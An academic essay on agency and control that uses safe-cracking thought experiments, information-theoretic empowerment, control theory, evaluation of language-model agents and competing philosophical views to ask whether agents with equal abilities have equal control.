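Suppose a burglar doesn't know the combination and the safe is silent. There are 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, possible combinations. She may have to try all of them, and on average she will try about half. If each attempt takes five seconds, trying every combination takes about 58 days without a break.

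Now suppose the safe has a defect that makes each dial click when it reaches the right number. The burglar can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the second. She needs at most 100 settings for each dial, or 300 in all, which takes 25 minutes. On average, she needs about 150 settings in all.

The clicks help because they let the burglar solve for each dial separately, so the numbers of settings on the three dials are added instead of multiplied. A fourth dial would raise the maximum number of attempts to 100 million for the silent safe but only to 400 for the clicking one. In Simon's version with ten dials, a blind search takes fifty billion billion attempts on average, while a search with clicks takes 500. The dials must click separately, however. A single click when all three were right would be useless, because the burglar could already find that out by trying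 the door.

Suppose that the burglars at the two safes are exact duplicates, each able to turn any dial to any number. With unlimited time, both can ensure that the safe opens by trying every combination. But if the police arrive after an hour, each has time for only 720 settings. The burglar at the clicking safe is still certain to succeed because the clicks give him feedback, while the other, who gets no such feedback, has a chance of about one in 1,400.

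JOINT, the claim that basic abilities and environment together fix overall control, faces a problem if hearing is not an ability. Suppose a deaf burglar and a hearing burglar have equally skilled hands and face the same safe, whose clicks are too faint to feel. The clicks let the hearing burglar open the safe before the police arrive, but they don't help the deaf burglar, who can't open it in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts a power as an ability only if it is a power to act, so speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not. Hearing a click seems closer to understanding French than to speaking it. If hearing is not an ability, the two burglars can have the same basic abilities and environment but different overall control. To keep JOINT, one would have to hold fixed what agents can perceive as well as what they can do.

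### Should knowledge count as an ability?

A similar problem arises when an agent lacks knowledge. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe. She can dial its combination as easily as any other number, but she doesn't know that it is the right one. Schwarz thinks that "Maisy can open the safe" is true in one sense and false in another. She can open it *effectively*, because there is something she could decide to do that would open it. She has the skill and the opportunity, but she cannot open it *transparently*, because she doesn't know which decision that is.

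The distinction affects what it makes sense to ask of Maisy. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, someone who knew the combination could reasonably advise her to dial 448-961-5237, but it would be no use advising her to open the safe.

A Cartesian frame can represent either sense, at least roughly. If the frame has one column, for the actual combination, then one of Maisy's rows opens the safe, so she can ensure that it opens. If it has a column for each combination she can't rule out, no row opens the safe in every column, so she can't ensure it. What Maisy controls in the frame therefore depends on whether we include columns for possibilities that are open only because she doesn't know the combination.

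Not all ignorance takes away transparent ability. Schwarz imagines Dotty in a room with one unlocked door, which she wrongly believes is locked. He thinks she can open it, even in the transparent sense, because she knows what to do if it can be opened at all. But if there are three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a locked door sets off an alarm and locks the unlocked one, Dotty can get out only by luck. A different door works in each of the three possible cases, and no single choice works in all of them.

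These cases suggest an objection to any argument based on equal basic abilities. Knowledge may itself be an ability, or part of one, and then Maisy and a locksmith who knows the combination have different abilities. Gilbert Ryle identified knowing how to do something with being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree, and hold that someone who knows how to do something knows, of some way, that it is a way to do it. A retired ski instructor who can no longer ski may still know how, since she can teach others. Her case suggests that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, though Ryle's defenders reply that she still has the ability in a general sense.

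If we accept the objection and compare only agents with the same knowledge, JOINT is easier to defend. Maisy and the locksmith have equally good hands and face the same safe, but only one of them can open it at the first attempt. If their knowledge counts among their abilities, their abilities differ, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

Holding knowledge fixed is much less help in defending EQUALITY, the claim that agents with the same abilities have the same control in any environment. Two exact duplicates of the locksmith could stand in front of two safes, both sure that the combination is 448-961-5237, when the owner of the second safe had changed it that morning. The first locksmith would open her safe and the second would not, so their control would differ even though their beliefs were the same. A defender of EQUALITY could reply that only the first knows the combination, because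 nobody can know something false. But then exact duplicates may differ in what they know, so knowledge depends partly on the environment. Requiring the locksmiths to have the same knowledge would mean requiring their safes to have the same combination, which is no longer a condition on the agents alone.

A further difficulty is that the two burglars can start with the same knowledge, but it soon differs only because their safes do. At the start, neither needs to know the combination or whether her safe clicks. Both then listen as they turn the first dial, and only one hears anything. To hold their knowledge fixed throughout the hour, we would have to stop the first burglar from learning from the clicks.

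Simon traces selectivity in problem solving to two sources, feedback during the search and previous experience. A burglar who opened a safe yesterday can go straight to the right numbers today. This advantage is in her memory, so a duplicate of her would share it, but it helps only with a safe that has the same combination. If the owner has changed the combination, she needs feedback from the dial's clicks again.

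An agent that knows which column of a Cartesian frame it is in can choose its row based on that column, so it can ensure an outcome if every column has some row that produces it. But this knowledge doesn't make new outcomes possible, just as knowing the combination to a safe doesn't help an agent open it if the door is welded shut.

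## Control measured as information

The more an observer could learn about an agent's actions from what happens afterwards, the more difference those actions make. Someone who sees a working safe open learns that its owner dialled the right combination, but if the door were welded shut, she would learn nothing about what he dialled, because it would stay shut whatever he did. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, measures how much the observer could learn.

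Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally likely things happened takes two such questions, and which of eight takes three. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

### From actions to sensors

In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring an agent's control in the way engineers measure a telephone line. A *channel* turns a signal that somebody sends into a signal that somebody receives, perhaps with errors. Its *capacity* is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and what the agent later senses as the signal received. Everything in between, including the agent's own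 body, belongs to the channel. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum taken over p(aⁿ)

- Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later.
- I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the sensor state carries, on average, about the actions.
- p(aⁿ) gives the probability with which the agent chooses each sequence, and "max" means that we use whichever probabilities make the mutual information largest.

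Mutual information is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S), the *entropy* of S, is our uncertainty about what the agent will sense when we don't know its action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we do. The second term is zero if the action settles what the agent senses, and it equals the first if the action makes no difference, in which case the two cancel.

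Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it does not depend on the agent's habits. Locke's prisoner and his twin in the unlocked room behave the same way, since both stay where they are. But if the twin chose between staying and leaving with equal probability, his final location would carry one bit of information about his choice. The prisoner would end up inside whatever he chose. The twin's empowerment is therefore 1 bit and the prisoner's is 0.

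The link between actions and results must also be causal. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that finding this link requires intervening on the action, not just observing it. From observation alone, a cock that crows just before dawn would seem to control the sunrise, but making it crow at midnight would not make the sun rise.

### One agent with four moves

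Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and senses only which cell it is in. When each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. On an open grid the four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

In a corridor that runs from east to west, the same agent hits a wall and stays where it is if it tries to go north or south. It can end up in three cells, including its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The blocked moves still contribute because the agent can tell staying from moving. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to go east, go west and stay put a third of the time each. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits.

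If every move leaves the agent in the same cell, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Its empowerment is also 0 if a storm carries it to a random cell whatever it does. What the agent senses then changes from step to step, but doesn't depend on its actions.

Errors reduce empowerment faster than one might expect. Suppose an agent has one action for turning a lamp on and another for turning it off, and each misfires 10 per cent of the time and does what the other should have done. If the agent chooses both equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before we know the action. Once we know it, this much remains:

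H(S|A) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

With a success rate of 0.9, the agent's empowerment is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, which is only about half what it would be if its actions always succeeded. With a success rate of 0.6 it is 0.03 bits, and with 0.5 it is zero, because the lamp then behaves the same way whichever action the agent chooses.

If the success rate falls to zero, however, empowerment goes back up to 1 bit. Each action now always does what the other should, so an observer could tell from the lamp which action the agent took. This makes sense if the agent knows that the wires are crossed, since it can use the other action. If it doesn't know, it gets the opposite of what it wants every time, and on Shepherd's account it has no control over the lamp. Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's choices make, whether or not the agent gets what it intends.

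### One state or many

The same agent has more empowerment in some places than in others. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish its empowerment in one state r of the world from its average over states:

E(r) = max I(A; S | r)

E(R) = p(r₁)E(r₁) + p(r₂)E(r₂) + ...

If the agent with four moves spends half its time in the open, a quarter in the corridor and a quarter in a dead cell, its average is (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 1.58) + (0.25 × 0), or about 1.4 bits, although it doesn't have exactly that amount in any of the three places. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calculates a similar average for a lattice in which each site points up or down. Flipping a site reverses what it senses, which gives it 1 bit, unless its neighbours are evenly split between up and down, when flipping changes nothing it can sense and it has 0 bits. The average in bits is therefore the probability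 that the neighbours are not evenly split. Both examples average over the states of one world, and averaging over different worlds is a separate problem.

The average E(R) assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. For an agent that doesn't know, we first average the results of each action over the states and then calculate the capacity. If the lamp also depends on a hidden switch in the cellar, the button still determines whether the lamp lights for either position of the switch, so E(R) is 1 bit. But if both positions are equally likely and the agent cannot see the switch, the lamp lights half the time whether or not the agent presses the button, so an agent that senses only the lamp has 0 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that not knowing the state can lower empowerment but never raise it.

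Likewise, Maisy, who doesn't know the combination to the safe, has 1 bit of control given the actual combination but 0 bits if we average over all the combinations she thinks equally likely.

### A ceiling on empowerment

CEILING is the claim that basic abilities set an upper limit on overall control. If we measure control by empowerment, we can prove it. Suppose an agent has k actions to choose from at each of n steps:

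1. There are kⁿ possible sequences of actions.
2. Uncertainty about which sequence the agent chose is greatest when all of them are equally likely, so H(Aⁿ) is at most log₂ kⁿ, which equals n log₂ k.
3. What the agent senses cannot carry more information about its actions than there was uncertainty about them, so I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) is at most H(Aⁿ).
4. So Eₙ is at most n log₂ k.

Control measured as mutual information is never negative, and it is exactly zero when the agent's actions have no effect on the environment. An agent with one button can have at most 1 bit of control for each chance to press it, and an agent with four moves can have at most 2 bits per step. The environment determines where an agent's control falls between zero and the maximum its actions allow.

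An agent that takes n actions, each chosen from k options, has at most n log₂ k bits of control, even if it responds to what it observes. Such an agent chooses among policies, which usually far outnumber sequences of actions, but its choice of policy can affect the world only through those n actions, each of which carries at most log₂ k bits.

An agent's empowerment may never get near its ceiling. Salge and colleagues describe a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences to choose from, so its ceiling is about 11.6 bits. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cells, from which the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach 46. Even on an endless grid without walls it could reach only 61, because so many sequences end in the same cell.

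The proof does not support COMPARABILITY, the claim that agents with the same basic abilities never differ much in control. Two duplicates who can press a button once differ by at most 1 bit, which might be considered small, but the difference can grow without limit if they can press it at every step. Suppose one duplicate's button is dead, while the other's prints a mark on a moving strip of paper. If they sense only the paper, they differ by n bits after n steps. For the same reason, CEILING holds only for a given number of steps.

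It also holds only because empowerment ignores how much an outcome matters. The button that lights a lamp and the button that opens a dam each give 1 bit of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that applies to any agent without first deciding what is good for it. They count a flash that an agent in a dark place can produce and see, whether or not the flash is useful. Salge and colleagues compare empowerment to being prepared. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

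Counting every bit equally is a reasonable way to value options when nobody knows what they will be for, but it ignores the people living below a dam whose lives depend on one of those bits. Weighting each bit by the number of lives that depend on it would take account of them, but it would also remove the upper limit on control, because a bigger dam could always put more lives at stake.

Goals cause a similar problem. Salge and colleagues admit that an agent designed to maximise its empowerment won't pursue an assigned goal if reaching it would leave the agent with few options. A robot designed this way would be a poor choice for repairing a cable at the end of a narrow tunnel, for example.

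### What sensing adds

Control often means keeping something the same, as when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on this kind of control, which he called the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose there are eight kinds of weather, and a gardener wants to keep her greenhouse at one temperature by adjusting the vents. Suppose also that with any one setting of the vents, each kind of weather produces a different temperature. If the vents have only one setting, she gets eight temperatures. With two settings she can reduce the number to four at best, and to get it down to one she needs eight settings. In general:

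number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If the weather has 3 bits of variety and the agent's response has 1 bit, the temperature keeps at least 2 bits. So in one step, an agent with k actions can put at most log₂ k bits of information into the world and, under Ashby's condition, remove at most log₂ k bits of variety from it.

The gardener can reach these limits only if she knows what the weather is. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove how much such knowledge can be worth. They compare a *closed-loop* controller, which observes a system before acting on it, with an *open-loop* controller, which does not:

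ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the amount by which the closed-loop controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state. ΔH_open is the largest reduction an open-loop controller could achieve, and I(X; C) is the information the closed-loop controller gets from observing the state X. Each bit of this information allows at most one bit of reduction beyond ΔH_open.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the state, both states are still equally likely after it acts, so it removes no uncertainty. If it can see the state, it flips the system only when the state is 1. The system then always ends in state 0, and the controller has removed the whole bit of uncertainty. If the controller's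 reading is right only 90 per cent of the time, the reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the state. Acting on it leaves the system in state 0 nine times out of ten, which removes the same 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The paper calls a controller optimal when every bit of information it has about the state removes a bit of uncertainty, as happens here.

Some actions work just as well without information. If the controller had a reset button that put the system in state 0 from either state, it could remove the whole bit without observing which state the system was in. A roof keeps the rain off whether or not anyone has read the forecast. Better senses give an agent more control only where it needs to look or listen, as the burglars did at the clicking safe.

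Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control involves more than reducing uncertainty. A lamp that is always dark leaves no uncertainty about its state, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read. Their inequality also covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the version for several steps is very weak and may fail for some strategies, because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action. A burglar relies on this connection when she leaves the first dial where it clicked and moves on to the second.

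### How far ahead to look

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which we measure empowerment, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two worlds. Suppose an agent has four buttons, and a screen shows one of four colours depending on which button the agent pressed last. The screen can end up in only four ways, however many times the agent presses. In another world, the same four buttons control a printer. Two print a dot, two leave a gap, and the paper keeps the whole sequence. With one press, the screen has more possible outcomes than the printed paper (four against two), but with three presses the paper has more (eight against four).

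| Number of presses | Screen | Printer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits |

After one press, the agent has more empowerment with the screen. After two, it has the same empowerment in both worlds, and after four it has more with the printer, which can have produced any of 16 patterns by then. The agent's abilities and the two worlds stay the same throughout. Sometimes the purpose of the comparison determines which horizon to use. A few seconds are enough to assess how well a pedestrian can dodge a bicycle, but too short to learn much about how much control she has over her career.

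*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a less artificial example. An agent moves left or right around a ring. In one version of the world, the effect of a move depends on a phase that changes over time, so the order of the moves matters much more than in the other version. Over one step, the agent's median empowerment is 1.05 bits in both versions, so a one-step comparison would suggest that they give the agent equal control. Over two steps, it is 1.66 bits where the effect depends on the phase and 1.12 bits where it doesn't.

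A longer horizon is not always better. On a small grid, an agent with enough steps can get from any cell to any other, so every position scores the same. Salge and colleagues describe a similar effect when the agent's sensors record every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different sensor state, so an agent with k actions and n steps has empowerment n log₂ k in every world, even one where its actions affect nothing else. EQUALITY would be true for such agents, because those with the same actions would have equal empowerment everywhere, but they would be certain to control only the records of their own actions.

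A long horizon can also mislead in a noisy world if we assume, as most early calculations did, that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows this with a grid coloured like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a far corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is on. If it must commit to a sequence, its empowerment on the board falls as the horizon grows from one step to six. Its empowerment is highest in a safe, narrow corridor that leads to the board, so an agent maximising empowerment would stay there, even though it could travel safely around the board by looking before each move.

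Gregor and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on ordinary grids, with a random push after each step. On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, the agent that committed to 25 moves in advance could reliably reach the equivalent of about 4.7 different states, compared with about 45.9 for the agent that looked as it went. Feedback made a large difference here, although Salge and colleagues had expected it to make little difference in most cases. But the figures also depend on how well each agent learned.

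### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment to count only effects that the agent can sense. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, the patient will never know that she has this control. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism.

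Salge and colleagues report an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, it has more empowerment near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not sense it, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box, even though its actions affect the box just as much. If the box is too heavy to push, the agent has less empowerment near it because the box is in the way, and sensing the box makes no difference.

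Because empowerment measures only an agent's influence on its own sensors, it can miss what the agent does to other people. An operator who opened a dam and never heard about the flood would have no empowerment over the valley. We can avoid this result by replacing the agent's sensors with the outcomes we care about. Tsiokos does this with what he calls an output lens, such as the agent's position on the ring, and says his results depend on the choice of lens and horizon.

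Empowerment also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, as does the number of options in a Cartesian frame. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same outcome if we look only at which page is showing, but different ones if we include what the reader feels. However, extra detail raises empowerment only if the agent's actions affect that detail.

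Experiments by Gregor and colleagues illustrate this with a learning program. After the program acts, one part of it infers from the final observation what the program did. The program gets a reward when the inference is correct, so it learns courses of action whose results it can distinguish. Its average reward is an estimate of its empowerment. In one experiment, two objects moved at random around a four-room environment. The program could observe them but not affect them, and it reached the same empowerment as it did without them.

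In the other experiment, the program received images of two handwritten digits. It could raise or lower either digit by one or leave both alone, and each digit then appeared in a randomly chosen person's handwriting. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits. Over a sequence of ten actions, the program's empowerment was about 6.6 bits, which corresponds to 99.5 states. It had learned to control nearly the full range of digit pairs, and the variety of handwriting had not inflated its score.

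Tsiokos ran two tests for the opposite mistake of crediting an agent with control that it lacks. In one, a system changes over time but has only one action available. Its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. This follows from the ceiling, since n log₂ 1 is 0, so the test checks the program calculating empowerment more than the measure itself. In the other test, an outside schedule determines what happens and the agent's actions do nothing. The agent's empowerment is 0 bits if the model is correct, but is calculated as 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the agent's action. The formula cannot reveal this mistake, because it starts from a list of the agent's actions. One has to intervene to find it, as the farmer did with the cock.

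He also found that the agent's median empowerment over two steps rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits when he increased its "skill", so that its moves slipped less often. It would have risen by the same amount if the agent's skill had stayed the same and a less slippery floor had reduced the slips equally. Empowerment depends on both the agent and its environment, so a difference in empowerment does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

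### Three classes of world

For a comparison across many worlds, we can turn to research on exploration. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, generated 200 worlds in each of three classes:

- *Dense Worlds* have 10 states and 4 actions. Any action can lead from any state to any other, with probabilities drawn at random.
- *Mazes* have 36 rooms and 4 actions. Each action tends to move the agent in one direction, but walls block some moves and 30 transporters take the agent back to a base.
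- *1-2-3 Worlds* have 20 states and 3 actions. In each state, one action leads to a single state, another to either of two, and the third to any of three.

Little and Sommer measured the mutual information between a randomly chosen action and the agent's state some steps later. This can be lower than the capacity, as it was for the agent in the corridor when it chose all four moves equally often. They found that actions had significantly more effect on later states in Mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds than in Dense Worlds. Agents in Mazes and Dense Worlds have the same number of actions, so both have a ceiling of 2 bits a step. Agents in 1-2-3 Worlds have fewer actions and a ceiling of only 1.58 bits. An agent with fewer actions can therefore have more control if its world is more predictable. However, the classes also differ in their number of states, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

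Little and Sommer mainly studied how quickly agents learn, and found that the worlds hardest to control were the easiest to explore. They compared an agent that had to continue from where its last action left it with one that could jump to any state before acting. The relative gap between their learning curves was only 0.02 in Dense Worlds, against 1.27 in 1-2-3 Worlds and 2.59 in Mazes. In Dense Worlds, even random actions taught an agent almost as fast as possible. In Mazes, an agent had to plan its route, which worked because its actions had lasting effects. Control doesn't guarantee that planning will help, though. For example, an agent may control its movements around an island very well and still have no way of learning about the mainland.

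### Certain and possible results

Psychologists have also asked when people feel in control. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025), 71 people played a game with virtual rooms, each a 3-by-3 grid. A gold coin would appear at random in one of the eight outer squares, and the experimenter would then choose the best available action for collecting it. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how unpredictable each action was. Each person chose 132 times which of two rooms they would rather be in, each time before seeing where the coin was.

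Suppose two rooms each have eight squares and two actions. In the first room, each action always leads to one particular square. In the second, each action leads at random to one of four squares, and the two actions together cover all eight. Empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, because the square the agent lands on always shows which action it took. The chance of getting the coin is also the same, one in four. But in the first room the agent can reach two squares with certainty and the other six not at all, while in the second it can reach any square but can't be certain of reaching the one it wants.

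Modirshanechi and colleagues devised a measure with an adjustable number, ℓ. If ℓ is above 1, the measure gives higher scores to rooms with squares that one can be certain of reaching. If ℓ is below 1, it gives higher scores to rooms where more squares are possible, and if ℓ is 1, it counts the distinct actions. This measure best explained the choices of 50 of the 71 people. A simple count of actions did better for 17, and a model that gave each room its own value did better for the other four. Of the 50, about two thirds preferred rooms with more possible squares, and one third preferred rooms with squares they could be certain of reaching. People who reported a stronger sense of being in charge of their own lives tended to have a lower ℓ, though the researchers say they need more data to be sure what this means.

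These choices show what people preferred, which may differ from how much control they had, and the game involved only a coin. But the choices make it doubtful that people mean a single quantity by "control". Two players could agree on which actions each room allowed and where each action might lead, and still disagree about which room gave them more control.

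## Comparing agents when environments vary

The players in the coin game compared two rooms for the same person, whereas an employer choosing between two electricians compares two people for the same house. COMPARABILITY, the claim that agents with the same basic abilities never differ much in overall control, is about the players' kind of comparison. But people design most tests, from school exams to software benchmarks, for someone in the employer's position. A test score is therefore little evidence for or against COMPARABILITY until we know what the testers held fixed.

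### Many agents in one place, one agent in many

Let C(a, e) again be agent a's overall control in environment e. The employer compares C(a, e) with C(b, e). A test of COMPARABILITY compares C(a, e) with C(b, f), where a and b have the same basic abilities and only the environments differ. If abilities and environments both differ, the result is hard to interpret. An average skier on a gentle slope may stay upright more often than an expert on sheet ice, so counting their falls would not show which was the expert.

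Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, find this confusion in tests of language models. They imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on one test. To carry out tasks, a model needs a *harness*, software that stores what the model has done, passes its commands to tools and handles errors. If both models ran in the same harness, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each model's developers built their own harness, the scores compare complete systems, and the weaker model may have scored higher because of its harness. If the testers kept one model and changed its harness or the websites it could reach, they would learn how stable its performance is, but not whether it performs better than another model.

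Zhu and colleagues liken comparing agents in different environments to motor racing. A faster lap doesn't show that a car has the better engine, because the driver, the tyres and the strategy also affect the time. They advise against merging such different results into a single ranking.

The environment can also make a system look less able than it is. Azure OpenAI, a service that gives customers access to language models, may block a request before it reaches the model. A test that records only final answers would wrongly count this as a failure of the model.

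### Does a hostile world hide agency or reduce it?

Blocking a model's request leaves its capacities unchanged. On an *internal view*, agency lies in the agent, so hostile surroundings in general may not reduce it either. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give the example of a poker game. The best player at the table may lose because she gets bad cards, but she would probably have won with other cards, so she still had the skill when she lost. They also argue that a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body can't carry out its intentions.

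To find that capacity, they look at how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react only to the present input. A simple thermostat is an example.
- Class II systems also keep a trace of past inputs, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs never changes.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

The simplest Class III system follows two equations:

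Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

At time t, the rule Tₜ turns the input Iₜ into the output Rₜ, with some random error εₜ. G then produces the next rule from the current rule and output. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that every Class III system is one.

They simulated one device of each class and fed all three the same signals. In one test the signal got steadily faster. The Class II device's sensitivity settled at a constant level, whereas the Class III device's sensitivity rose clearly once the signal was fast enough. Someone who measured only during the slow part would have missed that rise, so in this case the surroundings did limit what an observer could learn about the device.

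Exact duplicates always belong to the same class. If agency is adaptive information processing, duplicates are equally capable of it wherever they are, but they don't necessarily have equal control over their environments. If someone cut the wire that carries a Class III device's output, the device could keep adapting while controlling nothing outside itself. Dung, who thinks that locked-in syndrome diminishes a person's agency, would presumably say that the device had lost some agency too. Kagan and colleagues would say that the device had only lost a way to express its agency.

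Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also hold that agency comes from inside the agent, but they think the surroundings can reduce it as well as hide it. In their theory, larger structures called *fields* guide the smaller things within them. They contrast two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, while the other swims out to escape noisy children. Only the second swimmer moves away as an agent, because her guidance comes mainly from her own wish for quiet, which is a state of her brain. In general, they say, an agent has more agency when more of its guidance is internal and when it has more internal levels of guidance.

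Dung beetles use polarised light in the sky to walk away from a dung pile, and they got lost when experimenters hid the sky from them. According to Babcock and McShea, a lost beetle has *more* agency, because the sky no longer directs it. Likewise, a bacterium has more agency when it has no trail of food to follow, although it ultimately starves. Babcock and McShea accept these surprising consequences of their view and say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

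On this theory, an agent can gain agency while losing control over its surroundings. The beetle that can't see the sky has gained agency, but it can no longer reliably get its dung away from rivals. The theory also treats the current and the light alike, although the current takes the swimmer out whichever way she tries to go and the light helps the beetle go where it was already trying to go. If all outside guidance reduces agency, a hiker loses some whenever she looks at a map, even though Touchette and Lloyd's inequality allows information about the surroundings to increase an agent's control.

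Even on this internal view, which locates agency inside the agent, exact duplicates can have different amounts of agency, since one may be in a rip current and the other in a calm sea.

### Intelligence as a property of agent and context

On a *relational view*, what an agent can achieve is a property of the agent and its context together. Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend a relational view of intelligence in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, which is close to control.

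Their argument uses the idea of a *fink*, something that stops a disposition from showing just when it otherwise would. An example is a wire that can conduct electricity but goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. If a system has a disposition, there are conditions in which the system, as it actually is, would show it.
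3. So no system can have a disposition and also be what stops that disposition from showing. Such a system would be an *autofink*, and autofinks are impossible.
4. An agent without a suitable context generally fails at its tasks.
5. So an agent that had intelligence on its own would be an autofink.
6. So intelligence does not belong to the agent alone. It belongs to the agent together with its context.

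Barack and Jaegle first apply this test to a battery, a wire and a socket. The three together light any working bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair could do it, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together.

Barack and Jaegle then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wanders around Manhattan looking for a museum and eventually reaches it because the streets form a regular grid. Notto gets around more efficiently because he carries a notebook. Wotto has lost his phone on a walk in the woods, and without streets or notes he can't find his way back to his car. They conclude that the system that navigates is Otto in Manhattan, rather than Otto alone.

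The fourth premise supports less than Barack and Jaegle need. Wotto may still have the disposition to navigate a street grid even though he fails in the woods, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody is striking it. If the disposition is to navigate *when in a city with a grid*, Otto has it on his own, and so does Wotto. Barack and Jaegle say at one point that Otto passes their test because he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan. In the terms used for the tennis players, Wotto has kept a general ability but lost the opportunity to use it.

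Barack and Jaegle raise another objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, so it's unclear why the streets should be part of the system that navigates. They reply that whatever an agent needs for all types of task, such as oxygen to breathe, stays outside the system, while whatever it needs for only some types is part of the system. This rule might exclude language, which they count as part of an agent's context, because people need language for so many types of task. They don't claim that their conditions settle every case.

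Both sides can agree that Wotto doesn't get to his car and that an exact duplicate of him in Manhattan would probably reach the museum. On the relational view, the two men differ in intelligence, while on the internal view they have the same general abilities but can do different things with them. Either way, they differ in control, so EQUALITY fails on both views.

### Ranking agents on one scale

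Barack and Jaegle also claim that intelligences are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single scale ranks all agents in all contexts. They compare Fred, the best stone-axe maker of his prehistoric era, with George, who presses a few buttons in a factory in the year 3000. The factory makes tool parts very quickly, even when George isn't paying attention. George's output is far better than Fred's, but most of the difference comes from the factory, much as the dam accounts for the power of the agent who opens it with a button.

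A fairer comparison might imagine both men growing up in George's world. Barack and Jaegle reply that even this would not isolate Fred's talent. Part of his success came from traits that suited his own time, such as a willingness to obey a master through a long apprenticeship, and these might be useless in George's world.

Their argument about measurement has four steps:

1. Every measure of performance shows how well an agent does certain tasks in a certain context.
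2. There is no task in general. A set of tests with a weight for each is itself one particular task, that of getting a high total.
3. So a high total shows that an agent is good at that task in that context, not that it is more intelligent in general.
4. So we can't rank agents across all contexts without adding something, such as a choice of weights.

Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. Their average scores are equal if we weight the tests equally, but nothing about the agents requires those weights.

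This conclusion is weaker than the word "incommensurable" suggests. An electrician who does every job at least as well as her apprentice, and some jobs better, ranks above him under any weighting of the jobs, as long as every weight is positive. We can rank two such agents without choosing specific weights. Barack and Jaegle also allow comparisons on a single task, or on a total that someone has deliberately chosen, but they deny that any such total measures intelligence as such.

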